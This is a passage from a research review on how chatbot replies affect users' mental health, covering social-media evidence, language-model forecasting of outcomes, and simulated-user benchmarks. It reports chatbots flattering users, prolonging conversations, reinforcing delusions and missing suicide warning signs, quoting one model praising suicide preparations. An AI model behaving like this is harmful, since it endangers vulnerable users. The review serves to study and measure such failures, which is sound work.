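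### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Sceptics can now cite a large trial that found average effects of 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. They can also point to differences between countries. Over the past decade, young people's ratings of their lives fell by almost a point on a ten-point scale in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand but rose on average in the rest of the world, according to the University of Oxford (2026). Yet teenagers everywhere use social media in similar ways. The World Happiness Report (2026) concludes that differences in how strongly use is linked to wellbeing can't account for the large falls. Across 47 countries, the gap in life satisfaction between students who feel they belong at school and those who don't is about six times the gap between light and heavy users of social media.

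Those who see substantial harm reply that an average over all adults is the wrong measure. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, and no other group clearly benefited. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but critics of Instagram had worried about this group most. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026), in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, found a similar pattern in a survey of more than 270,000 students. Girls who used social media for under an hour a day were the most satisfied, and satisfaction was lower among those who used it more.

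The best causal evidence that social media harms mental health still comes from Facebook's arrival at colleges. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that the rollout could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students over two decades, under assumptions they call relatively strong. A trial in which individuals quit for a few weeks can't refute this, because it doesn't measure effects on a community or the effects of growing up with social media.

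According to the summary of the same World Happiness Report, heavy social media use provides "an important part of the explanation" for the decline in young people's wellbeing in some countries. The summary also notes that major public reports have drawn different conclusions from much the same research. The evidence seems good enough to say that Facebook slightly harms the average adult user, and that the effect on young women is probably larger. It is still unclear how much of the decline among young people social media explains.

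*Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned field experiment in many countries, following pilots with 894 people in three. Researchers could also study Australia, which raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16 in December 2025. This changes whole communities, as Facebook's arrival did, but it took effect everywhere in the country at once, so no Australian town can serve as an unaffected comparison. Researchers could compare teenagers just below and just above 16, but many of them are friends with each other, so the restriction may affect both groups.

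### Which lessons apply to chatbots

Chatbots remove one of the main obstacles to measuring these effects, because the company has a log of every reply each user received. Braghieri and colleagues knew when a college got Facebook but not what any student saw there. With chatbot logs, nobody has to rely on users' estimates of how long they talked or what about. The logs still leave out conversations with other companies' chatbots and whatever the user did after closing the app.

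The problem of too many defensible analyses may be worse for chatbots than for social media. Thousands of people can see the same post, but a chatbot composes each reply for one person, so researchers have to group replies by features such as reassurance or endorsement before they can compare them. They have to choose how to define and combine those features, as well as how to measure wellbeing and which controls to use. Their findings will be more credible if they publish their analysis plan in advance or report the results of every reasonable analysis.

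Community effects may be weaker for chatbots than for social media, since a chatbot is useful even if none of the user's friends have it. They could still exist, though. If half of a school year starts confiding in chatbots, the other half will have fewer friends who call them with a problem, and a trial that pays individual students to stop would miss this. Social comparison may also work differently. Users can't compare their lives with a chatbot's, but in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues they may have compared their friends' patience with the chatbot's.

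Developers could also improve on the diary studies by randomly changing a chatbot's style from day to day and asking the same user about their mood. Randomization would rule out the possibility that bad days caused the style, but it would not make small effects on one person measurable. With half of the days in each style, detecting an effect of 0.06 SD of one person's daily variation in mood would take about 8,700 days, or 24 years. Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD would take about four months if each day's effect was gone by the next morning. To measure delayed effects, developers would have to keep each style for weeks at a time and follow the person for much longer.

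## How well language models forecast psychological outcomes

No published study appears to have directly tested whether language models can predict how a model's reply will affect a user weeks later. The best evidence would come from giving a model a conversation, asking it to predict the later effect of one of its own or another model's replies, and comparing the prediction with follow-up data. Researchers have tested models on related tasks, from identifying the emotion in a Reddit post to forecasting trial results, and models do fairly well at some of them. But a model can score well on most of these tasks without being able to predict the effect of a reply.

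### How a forecast can be accurate without predicting an effect

Suppose people's PHQ-9 scores, taken a few weeks apart, have a correlation of 0.88. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.77, so one set of scores explains 77% of the variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) in the other.

Suppose half of these people, chosen at random, use a chatbot that worsens their final score by 0.06 SD, the difference that Kirk and colleagues found between topics. A gap of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups explains d²/4 of the variance, so the chatbot would explain 0.06²/4, or about 0.1%, of the variance in final scores.

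The table compares three forecasters in this situation. It uses the SD of 5.8 points from the trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues analysed.

| What the forecaster knows | Correlation with the final score | Typical error on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first score | 0.8800 | 2.755 points |
| The first score, who had which chatbot, and the chatbot's exact average effect | 0.8805 | 2.749 points |
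| Only who had which chatbot, and its exact average effect | 0.03 | 5.797 points |

A company could truthfully advertise a correlation of 0.88 for a forecaster that used no text from the conversation. The forecaster in the bottom row provides exactly the information a developer needs to choose between the two chatbots, even though it looks useless.

The 0.88 figure is invented, but real figures are not much lower. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (Hur, Heffner and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations of 0.78 and 0.84 between PHQ-9 scores taken three weeks apart.

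Forecasting the change in someone's score, instead of the final score, only partly solves the problem. Because of regression to the mean, a forecaster can predict some of the change from the first score alone.

### Recognising how someone feels now

A model that misreads how a person feels today will probably struggle to predict how they will feel next month. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotion. The emotion word was hidden, and the models had to fill it in. In one post, the hidden word was "afraid" because the person had just got a part in a film and the director did not know they had never acted.

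The models, which included GPT-4o, rarely chose the exact word. This test is harsh because it counts a near-synonym such as "scared" as wrong, so the researchers also compared the basic emotions behind each word. Some models did better on that measure, but they still missed contextual cues that mattered to the writer.

In *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026), 12 models estimated the wellbeing questionnaire scores of 111 people in Scotland from transcripts of each person describing a typical day in lockdown for a minute or two. The best statistically significant correlation between the estimates and the real scores was 0.44, which is reasonably good for so little text.

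The paper's headline correlation of 0.8 is misleading because it leaves out the quarter of speakers whose scores the model predicted worst. Nobody could do this with a real forecast, because it requires knowing the actual scores. It would also make any forecaster look more accurate. Even guesses that matched the actual scores in average and spread but were otherwise unrelated to them would show a correlation of about 0.46 after the worst-predicted quarter was left out.

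All 12 models also underestimated the speakers' wellbeing on average, some by more than 30 points on a scale where the real average was 92. A correlation does not reveal this error, because it stays the same if every guess is 30 points too low. A chatbot with this bias would rate most of its users as being in trouble.

### Predicting later symptoms from what people write

Hur and colleagues tested whether people's written answers help predict later scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, when their first score is already known. In two studies with a total of 467 people, participants spent about ten minutes answering nine neutral questions based on the PHQ-9. Human raters and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) judged how positive or negative the answers sounded. Among people with the same first score, those whose answers sounded more negative had higher PHQ-9 scores three weeks later. ChatGPT's ratings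 predicted later scores almost as well as the human ratings did, while a program that counted emotional words did not improve the prediction.

The improvement was small. ChatGPT's ratings explained about 4% of the variance that the other predictors had left unexplained in one study, and 2% in the other. Predictions of how much each person would change, based on the human ratings, first scores and details such as age, correlated at 0.43 with the real changes in one study but only 0.17 in the other.

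Messages added even less in a much larger study of people in treatment. *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes* (Hentati Isacsson, Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues, 2025) used records from 6,613 patients in Stockholm who had 12 weeks of online cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The models used data from the first four weeks to predict which patients would finish with few symptoms or with half as many as they started with. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

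| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early symptom scores | 70% |
| Messages between patient and therapist | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

These patients had exchanged an average of about 3,200 words with their therapists, so the models had far more text than in the study by Hur and colleagues. But the main text model, an older type called BERT, could process only about 500 words or pieces of words per patient. A version that processed more did no better. A current chat model could process all of the text and might extract more information from it, but it would still have to predict outcomes better than a few questionnaire scores do.

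Some text may be more useful for comparing replies than for predicting who gets better. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, Abdou, Sahi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate messages from the therapy platform Talkspace for psychological distance, the degree to which a person looks at a problem as if from outside. A summary by d’Oleire Uquillas, *Can Your Therapist’s Words Help You Heal?*, reports that clients improved more if their language became more distanced, and also if their therapists encouraged them to look at problems this way.

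Stepping back is close to the opposite of rumination, so a forecaster might reasonably prefer a reply that asks the woman with the silent friend how the week will look to her in a year. But people who are already recovering may find stepping back easier, and therapists may suggest it when they see that a client is ready.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of data, because it predicts PHQ scores from the language in people's own ChatGPT histories. The researchers also had a model label signs of sycophancy in some of the replies. Researchers could use such records to link what a chatbot wrote to how its users felt, but not to establish the effect of the replies, because nobody randomised them.

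### Predicting what a conversation changes

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built a counselling program called PUMA that makes a prediction of roughly the right form:

P(client's next state | current state, counsellor's action)

PUMA can therefore compare the predicted outcomes of two actions. Luo and colleagues tested it on transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Each turn had a label showing whether the client was not yet considering a change, considering one or preparing for one. PUMA predicted the next label correctly 72% of the time, compared with 23% for an earlier counselling program. On a second set of transcripts, its accuracy was 53%.

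These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the label changed. If most clients stay at the same stage from one turn to the next, a forecaster who always predicts "no change" would also do well. The counsellors in the transcripts chose their actions to suit the client, so PUMA may have learned which actions go with which clients instead of what the actions do. The results suggesting that PUMA counsels people better come from simulated clients. All of its predictions are for the next turn, which is minutes away at most.

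In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) looked much further ahead, using each volunteer crisis counsellor's first 50 conversations on Crisis Text Line, an American support service, to predict whether the counsellor would improve over the following months or years.

The researchers matched each counsellor who later improved with one who did not but had a similar early success rate, so that a model could not simply pick out counsellors who began badly and had more room to improve. Their method then identified the improvers 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that read only the messages from unsuccessful conversations reached 57.5%. Predictions based on the small differences in early success that remained after matching reached 56.7%, suggesting that the influence of baseline scores is very hard to remove from a forecast.

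Part of the method scored each of the counsellor's replies by the change in the estimated risk that the person seeking help would suddenly leave. A forecasting model estimated this risk before the reply and again after the person had answered it. If the risk rose sharply, the researchers called the moment a downturn. A developer could calculate the same score for every chatbot reply, but it would not reliably measure harm. If someone reveals after a reply that they have been thinking about suicide for weeks, the estimated risk may jump even though there was nothing wrong with the reply.

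A person's own history can also improve short-term predictions. For *Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 14 people wore a smartwatch that recorded their conversations for seven to ten days. A language model identified each person's habits, such as deflecting questions from people in authority, and used them to predict what that person would do next in a conversation. Another model scored these predictions from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.60, compared with 0.46 for predictions made without any personal history. The score fell back to 0.46 when the predictions used a different participant's habits, so the benefit came from using the person's own.

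### Predicting the results of experiments

Unlike most of these studies, randomised experiments show what a choice causes, and models are good at predicting their results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would answer in 70 survey experiments, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for experiments that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of effects. Most of the experiments measured answers given within minutes of reading something.

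The most impressive recent results come from economics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans of trials whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Without internet access, the models predicted the size of each effect and gave a range meant to contain the reported result 80% of the time.

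OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, made 862 predictions for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always predicting the average effect found in the other papers. For five of the six models, ranges intended to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%. The models' errors were also larger when their ranges were wider, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard a result was to predict.

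A median error of 0.053 SD is very good for these trials, but it would not be good enough for most chatbot trials. If a chatbot's true effect is 0.06 SD, someone who always predicts zero will be wrong by only 0.06 SD, barely more than GPT-6 Astra's median error. Some effects in the economics trials were much larger, which made it easier to distinguish a good forecaster from one who always predicts zero. Part of the measured error comes from chance variation in the trials, so the model's forecasts are somewhat closer to the true effects than 0.053 SD.

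The trials also had detailed plans that described the treatment and the people receiving it in advance, and models tended to do better when the plans were longer. A month of conversation with a chatbot, however, depends on what each user decides to type.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, showed that predicting people's responses and predicting treatment effects are different skills. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small, older language models predicted each person's beliefs, actions and support for policies. Li and Ji compared them with two simple regression models fitted to real answers.

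| Average error, on a 100-point scale | Language models | Regression models |
|---|---|---|
| A person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| The average effect of a message | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted individuals' answers nearly as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were twice as large. Showing the models answers from similar people improved their predictions of individual answers but, in eight of nine comparisons, worsened their predictions of effects. A developer who tuned a chatbot's forecasts to match users' scores could therefore make the forecasts less useful for choosing replies.

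The models also overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in the human data but 0.39 in the answers GPT-4o-mini simulated. If a forecaster makes the same mistake about chatbot users, it will overestimate how likely someone who feels reassured is to call the friend.

Newer and larger models might avoid these errors, and the regressions had the advantage of real data. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers encouraging but weaker evidence on group decisions. It simulated people discussing foreign-policy problems in groups. The effects pointed in the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons, but random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, so the model's training data may have included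 them.

The table grades these tasks by how much they have in common with a direct test, which would need all three features.

| What the model predicts | A person's later state | The effect of a choice | A result for one individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present feelings (Shu and colleagues, Loweimi and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Later symptoms (Hur and colleagues, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues) | Yes, after three to eight weeks | No | Yes |
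| A client's next stage (Luo and colleagues) | Only one turn later | Partly, since nobody randomised the actions | Yes |
| A counsellor's development (Nguyen and colleagues) | Yes, after months or years | No | Yes |
| The results of economics trials (Vivalt) | Often | Yes | No, only averages for groups |

### What a sound test would involve

Researchers could run a direct test with methods they already use. To get a measurable effect, they would compare two styles of reply, each used for a month, instead of two single replies. One style might invite people to talk through what went wrong, and the other might help them decide what to do next.

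1. Volunteers complete the PHQ-9 and other questionnaires, and have a first conversation with an ordinary chatbot.
2. The forecaster reads all of this and predicts each person's score after style *a* and after style *b*, with an 80% range for each. The researchers lodge the predictions with someone outside the team.
3. Chance decides which style each person gets.
4. Everyone answers the same questionnaires after one week, four weeks and three months, including people who have stopped using the chatbot.

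Because the predictions are recorded in advance, the model cannot have already seen the results. The scores are also collected on fixed dates. If the researchers collected them only when people came back to the chatbot, they would hear mostly from those who still wanted its help, and might mistake those users' distress for an effect of the chatbot.

A language model's forecasts should be compared with several others. Comparison with a simple formula based on users' first scores would show how much the conversation improves prediction. Clinicians would read the same material and predict the same outcomes, and users would predict their own scores. These human forecasts may be less accurate than the formula's, as the therapists' were in the 2005 study by Hannan, Lambert and colleagues. Researchers could also compare the model's predictions with those of a different model to test whether its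 predictions about the effects of its own replies are too favorable.

A forecaster is well calibrated if its ranges and probabilities match what happens. About 80% of final scores should fall inside its 80% ranges, and about 10% of the people given a 10% chance of passing the PHQ-9 cut-off should pass it. But a forecaster could achieve this by giving everybody the same range, based on the average, so good calibration is not enough.

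The most important score is for the predicted difference between the two styles. Researchers can check this only in groups, because each person gets only one style. Suppose the forecaster predicts that 1,000 particular people will score two points higher after style *a* than after style *b*. About half of them will have been randomly assigned to each style. If those who got *a* average 9 points and those who got *b* average 7, the prediction was right for the group. If the averages are the same, it was wrong, even if the forecaster accurately predicted who was depressed. The researchers would repeat this for people with other predicted differences and check that the actual difference grows with the predicted one.

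They could also test whether following the forecaster's advice would have helped, by comparing people who by chance got the style it recommended for them with people who did not. If the advice is good, the first group should end up better off. But a forecaster that recommends *b* to everyone will also pass this test if *b* is better on average, and a developer could learn that from an ordinary trial. The forecaster is worth using for individuals only if following its advice works better than giving everyone the style that works best overall.

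The test would have to be large. If first and final scores correlate at 0.88, detecting an average difference of 0.06 SD takes about 1,000 people per style. Detecting that the effect is 0.06 SD larger in the half of users the forecaster classifies as vulnerable takes about 4,000 per style. The French trial of daily AI conversations had more than 12,000 participants, so a test of this size is feasible. Some participants would drop out during three months of follow-up, so the researchers would need to recruit more people.

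### How likely models are to pass

Language models were trained on much psychology, including research on rumination, reassurance and persuasion, and the results from economics suggest that they can use it to make numerical predictions. They are also improving. On the same questions from papers released since May 2026, the average squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. A chatbot's developer has a complete record of what both sides wrote, which few therapists have, and the smartwatch study suggests that a person's history can reveal habits that help with prediction.

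However, the record leaves out much of the person's life. Later events, such as losing a job, make final scores hard to predict. They should affect both randomised groups about equally, though, so they would not bias the comparison between replies. Facts that the user never mentions are a more serious problem. Suggesting that the woman ring her friend might help if the friend is busy, but it might hurt if the two of them had a bitter row she didn't mention.

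Models also have very little relevant training data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments, which improved its predictions for studies outside its training data. No comparable dataset exists for chatbot conversations. The largest trials had thousands of participants, and most followed them for only a few weeks.

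Preference training may also have given models their raters' tastes. A model trained to write replies people like may predict that those replies do people good. This is plausible but untested, and the evidence on models' biases is mixed. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not favour replies that took over a user's judgement, and the models that rated wellbeing from speech rated it too low. A sound test would settle the question by comparing the benefit a model predicts from warm replies with the benefit people get. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the right prediction would have been no average difference in emotional health after a month.

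On this evidence, a good model could already help developers decide which chatbot designs to test in a trial, especially where the effects may be large. There is much less reason to trust it to choose between two replies for a particular person, because that requires predicting smaller effects with less information, and ordinary measures of accuracy would not show whether those predictions were right.

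## Testing chatbots on simulated users over many turns

Developers can also look for delayed harms in advance by running long conversations between the chatbot and a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations, and no real person is harmed if the chatbot encourages a delusion or overlooks a suicide plan.

A typical test has four steps:

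1. Researchers build a profile of a user, for example from a reported case, someone's old posts or a donated chat history.
2. A language model plays that user for a fixed number of turns or sessions while the chatbot replies.
3. A classifier, or another language model acting as a judge, scores the transcript.
4. The researchers repeat the test with other profiles and chatbots and compare the scores.

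In some tests, researchers write all the user's messages in advance. Every chatbot then receives the same messages, but the simulated user can't react to its replies. A model that writes the user's messages during the conversation can react, though perhaps not as a person would.

### Scripts built from reported cases

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to serious harm, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to produce 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender, income and circumstances, and then to write messages in which each user got steadily worse, following clinical descriptions of how the condition develops.

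Four models answered these messages, producing about 157,000 replies. GPT-5-mini classified each reply as helpful (making harm less likely), harmful (making harm more likely) or neutral. Outside the opening small talk, it classified 53% of replies as helpful, 10% as neutral and 37% as harmful.

| Model | Helpful replies at the first stage of illness | Helpful replies at the fourth stage | Average over the six conditions |
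|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 68% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 49% | 44% |
| Euryale, popular for companionship and role-play | 26% | 27% | 26% |

Three of the four models did clearly better once the crisis was obvious, but they often missed subtler signs. For example, when one user in the suicide scenarios had set up automatic payments, written down their passwords and put the deed to their home in a folder for their niece, Gemma's reply called this "a very practical thing to do".

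The users' messages are scripted, so a user whom GPT-5 has just urged to get medical help sends the same next message as one whom Euryale has praised for fasting. The test therefore cannot show that any chatbot made a user worse. The models saw the whole conversation when they answered, but the judge saw only one exchange at a time, along with a description of the scenario and its expected harmful outcome. This makes the scores closer to a series of single-reply ratings than to a judgement of the conversation.

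### Users imitated from Reddit posts

For *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues simulated users who could react. They took Reddit posts from 1,166 people who often wrote in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group was 18,596 people who posted about subjects such as cooking, engineering and home repairs but not about mental health. The researchers matched the two groups on activity, word use and topics.

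To simulate each user, GPT-5-nano received five of a person's posts and an instruction to reply in that person's style, in one to three sentences. Each simulated user then talked with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns, counting both sides' messages.

The researchers scored the user's messages with a classifier they call DelusionScore. A language model first converts a message into 384 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₃₈₄, that represent its meaning. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, *w*, adds a constant, *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

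DelusionScore = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₃₈₄x₃₈₄))

The researchers chose the weights that best distinguished 1,500 posts in the first set of forums from 1,500 in the second. The score is therefore the estimated probability that a message belongs with the first set. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

| Chatbot | Average score, paranoia and similar forums | Average score, comparison group | Change per turn, paranoia and similar forums | Change per turn, comparison group | Change per turn when the chatbot knew the score |
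|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.37 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | 0.72 | 0.38 | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | 0.37 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

The paper's introduction puts the increase in the first group at an average of 233% "over" the comparison group, but doesn't show the calculation. The average scores in the table are only about twice as high. The comparison is between two kinds of simulated people, both talking to a chatbot, so it doesn't show how the first group would have fared with a human friend or with nobody.

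The evidence for the rise is weaker than the table suggests. When Shimgekar and colleagues repeated the analysis without matching, the first group's scores stayed flat with GPT-5 (−0.001 per turn) and barely rose with Qwen (+0.004). Matching had not removed any of the 1,166 people in that group, so the difference is puzzling. Their average scores were also higher without matching, at 0.81 to 0.91, which left less room to rise.

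The last column of the table comes from a test of a possible remedy. Before each reply, the researchers gave the chatbot the "delusion score" of the user's latest message and told it to respond accordingly. Scores then fell instead of rising. In one example, a simulated user keeps imagining a café that feels more like a memory than a fantasy. The ordinary chatbot agrees that it feels real, and the score climbs from 0.42 to 0.90. The chatbot that receives the scores explains that repetition can make an idea feel certain, and the score falls to 0.21.

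This intervention needs no retraining, but its benefit may not come from the number itself, since merely mentioning a delusion score hints that the user may be deluded. The researchers did not test a fixed warning without a score, which might have worked equally well. The simulated user was also very easy to persuade. Real delusions resist contrary evidence, so a person might have argued, felt insulted or switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

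### Timing and omissions over 60 sessions

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot gives the right kind of help at the right time after a crisis. Twenty-two people donated at least six months of their chatbot conversations. The researchers summarised what was going on in each person's life, then varied the person's tone and knowledge of health to create 1,584 profiles. Qwen 3-8B played these users for 60 sessions with Gemma 4-31B, which kept notes on earlier sessions.

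After 30 ordinary sessions, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In some simulations the user never mentioned it again, and in others they returned to it one to three times. Control simulations had no crisis. Counting three versions of each, there were 14,256 simulations.

Three mental-health professionals helped define which advice suits each stage of recovery:

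| User's state | Advice that counts as well timed |
|---|---|
| In immediate crisis | Getting through the moment, for example with a breathing exercise |
| Calmer but still hurting | Getting through the moment |
| Open to next steps | Setting up continuing support, such as booking counselling |
| Rebuilding a routine | Continuing support or longer-term treatment |

Advice counted as premature if it was ahead of the user's current stage, unless the user had asked for it or safety required it. It counted as lagging if the user was ready for more. A judge model, Llama 3.3-70B, checked each of the user's messages for signs of recovery. The user normally moved up a stage only after two messages with such signs.

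When the user did not bring up the crisis again, 20.8% of the chatbot's advice was premature, compared with 14.9% when they did. Some of the premature advice was specific to crises. In a comparison within the same simulations, 7.4% of advice was premature after a crisis and 2.3% in calm stretches. Users who were making no progress received more premature advice than users who were recovering steadily (18.4% compared with 10.1%).

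The chatbot said something the professionals considered unhelpful in only 1.8% of sessions, so it would have scored very well on a test that looked only for harmful statements. But it often left out help that they expected. When users did not bring up the crisis again, something was missing in 83% of sessions for anxiety, 61% for self-harm and 59% for suicidal thoughts. When they did, the figures fell to 67%, 38% and 31%. The chatbot most often left out follow-up or help with planning the next step.

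It is less clear that more follow-up would be better. Min and colleagues point out that asking about a past crisis might prevent a relapse or might be an unwelcome reminder. Their simulations cannot settle this because a script set in advance whether the user would recover, stall, waver or pretend to be fine, however good the chatbot's advice was. The researchers also tested only one chatbot, and their thousands of simulations represent the lives of only 22 people.

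### From a real opening message to later replies

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on simulation. It tests how chatbots answer 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 are real messages to ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection, and 647 are other WildChat messages that language models rewrote.

The researchers drew up rules with advice from psychologists and safety staff at AI companies. For example, a chatbot should not flatter users, claim to have feelings, offer itself as a replacement for human relationships or try to prolong a conversation beyond what the user wants. Models searched WildChat for messages that had led ChatGPT to break one of nine such rules. Three chatbots then answered each selected message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged their replies. If any of the three broke a rule, that rule became one of the 3,147 checks in the test.

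Among 26 models, the share of failed checks ranged from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, which was released 19 months later. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. The researchers selected messages likely to provoke violations, so these are not the rates that ordinary users encounter.

To find out whether a first reply predicts later ones, the researchers took 90 opening messages, each with replies from three chatbots, and continued all 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with another model playing the user. The chatbot went on to break a rule in 82.4% of conversations where its first reply had broken it and 45.9% of those where it had not, a relative risk of 1.79.

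The first reply therefore helps predict later violations, but a first reply without one is only weak evidence that later replies will also be free of them. The ratio also doesn't show that the first violation caused the later ones. Some topics may lead to flattery throughout a conversation, and some chatbots may flatter more in general.

Huang and colleagues also used 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT first broke a rule after its opening reply. Sixteen models wrote their own replies at that point in each conversation. The ranking was similar to that for opening messages (a correlation of 0.73), with Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still best. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th, largely because it used more flattery and artificially human speech in later turns. The users' messages were real, but they were written in response to ChatGPT, not the model being tested.

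### Whether simulated users behave like people

Researchers have mostly checked whether simulated users sound like the people they imitate. Shimgekar and colleagues measured the kinds of words used and found a correlation of 0.75 to 0.80 between a simulated user and the real person's posts, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for a random person's posts. Reviewers in Min and colleagues' study judged 87.9% of simulated messages and 88.0% of real ones faithful to the person's profile. These results suggest that simulated users imitate style well, but they don't show that a simulated user would change their mind, lose interest or get worse when the real person would.

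Simulated users sometimes seem to start behaving like assistants. In one of the published DelusionScore conversations, a simulated user from the comparison group begins by remarking on someone's large paycheck. By the eighth exchange, this user is offering to design price packages if the chatbot supplies the details of a buyer.

Simulated users also don't leave. Of the 322 real conversations behind EUDAIMONIA's unaltered messages, 190 ended after a single exchange, but its simulated users always stayed for three more. People who leave early miss whatever the chatbot would have said next, and people who stay for hundreds of messages may differ from them in important ways. A fixed-length simulation cannot capture the choice to leave or stay. A simulated user's decline is equally artificial when the script requires it.

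*SimAI* (2026) describes another way to simulate patients and acknowledges that its safety findings depend on whether the simulator is valid. One reason to doubt the simulator's validity is Li and Ji's finding that models tend to exaggerate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs.

### Whether the judges are right

The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human raters, but far from perfectly:

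| Study | What people checked | Agreement with the automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Whether 100 messages were delusion-related | 76% |
| Min and colleagues | What kind of advice 90 replies gave | 71% |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether 90 replies broke a rule | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | Whether 180 other replies broke a rule | 82% |

In the two checks by Huang and colleagues, the human raters agreed with each other 89% and 87% of the time, and the judge agreed with them nearly as often. On flattery, the judge agreed with the raters only 70% of the time, compared with 90% agreement among the raters.

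The choice of judge model affects chatbots' scores more than their rankings. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rescored the replies in EUDAIMONIA, the order of the chatbots hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.96). But GPT-5.4 found attempts to prolong the conversation in 79% of the relevant replies, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49%. A developer can therefore use one judge to compare two versions of a chatbot, but the violation rate depends partly on the judge.

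Judges may also favour models from their own company. Huang and colleagues found that any such bias in Claude Opus 4.6 was probably no more than a few points. In the test based on reported cases, GPT-5 led Gemma by 30 points, and the judge was a model from GPT-5's own company. If the bias is similar elsewhere, it is too small to explain that lead.

Most of these checks concern single messages or replies. To check whole conversations, two people read 100 transcripts from the DelusionScore study and judged whether delusion-related language had decreased. In 88% of cases, their judgments matched the chatbot version, with a decrease when the chatbot had been given the score and no decrease when it had not. This is encouraging, but the cautious replies may have revealed which version they were reading.

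None of the studies reports that the people who checked its scores were clinicians. Min and colleagues cite other work that involves clinical validation, including a framework Weilnhammer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Agreement with clinicians would be a stronger test of whether a judge recognises good care, though clinicians sometimes disagree with each other, as the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did.

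### What a rising score leaves unknown

If someone's DelusionScore rises during a conversation, their later messages resemble posts from the chosen forums more than their earlier messages did. The resemblance can be loose. The opening remark about a large paycheck scored 0.45, slightly more than the café user's first message about a different life that felt "more real than this one". Some of the forums are also about experiences that are not delusions, such as depersonalisation, in which people feel unreal but usually know that this is only a feeling.

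Even a perfect measure of a person's language would not show how convinced they are. Their score could rise because they are writing a story, because they trust the chatbot enough to describe a fear they have had for years, or because they are becoming ill. It could also fall because they dropped the subject when the chatbot seemed to disapprove. Researchers would have to question the person afterwards to distinguish these cases, as Morrin and colleagues propose, which they cannot do when the user is simulated.

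None of the four main studies checked its results against what later happened to real users. Researchers could do this with chatbots that have already been tested in a randomised trial. For instance, they could have simulated users talk with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots from the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, and see whether the simulations reproduce the trial's results for social satisfaction and emotional wellbeing. A fair test would need trials whose results were published after the simulating model's training data was collected.

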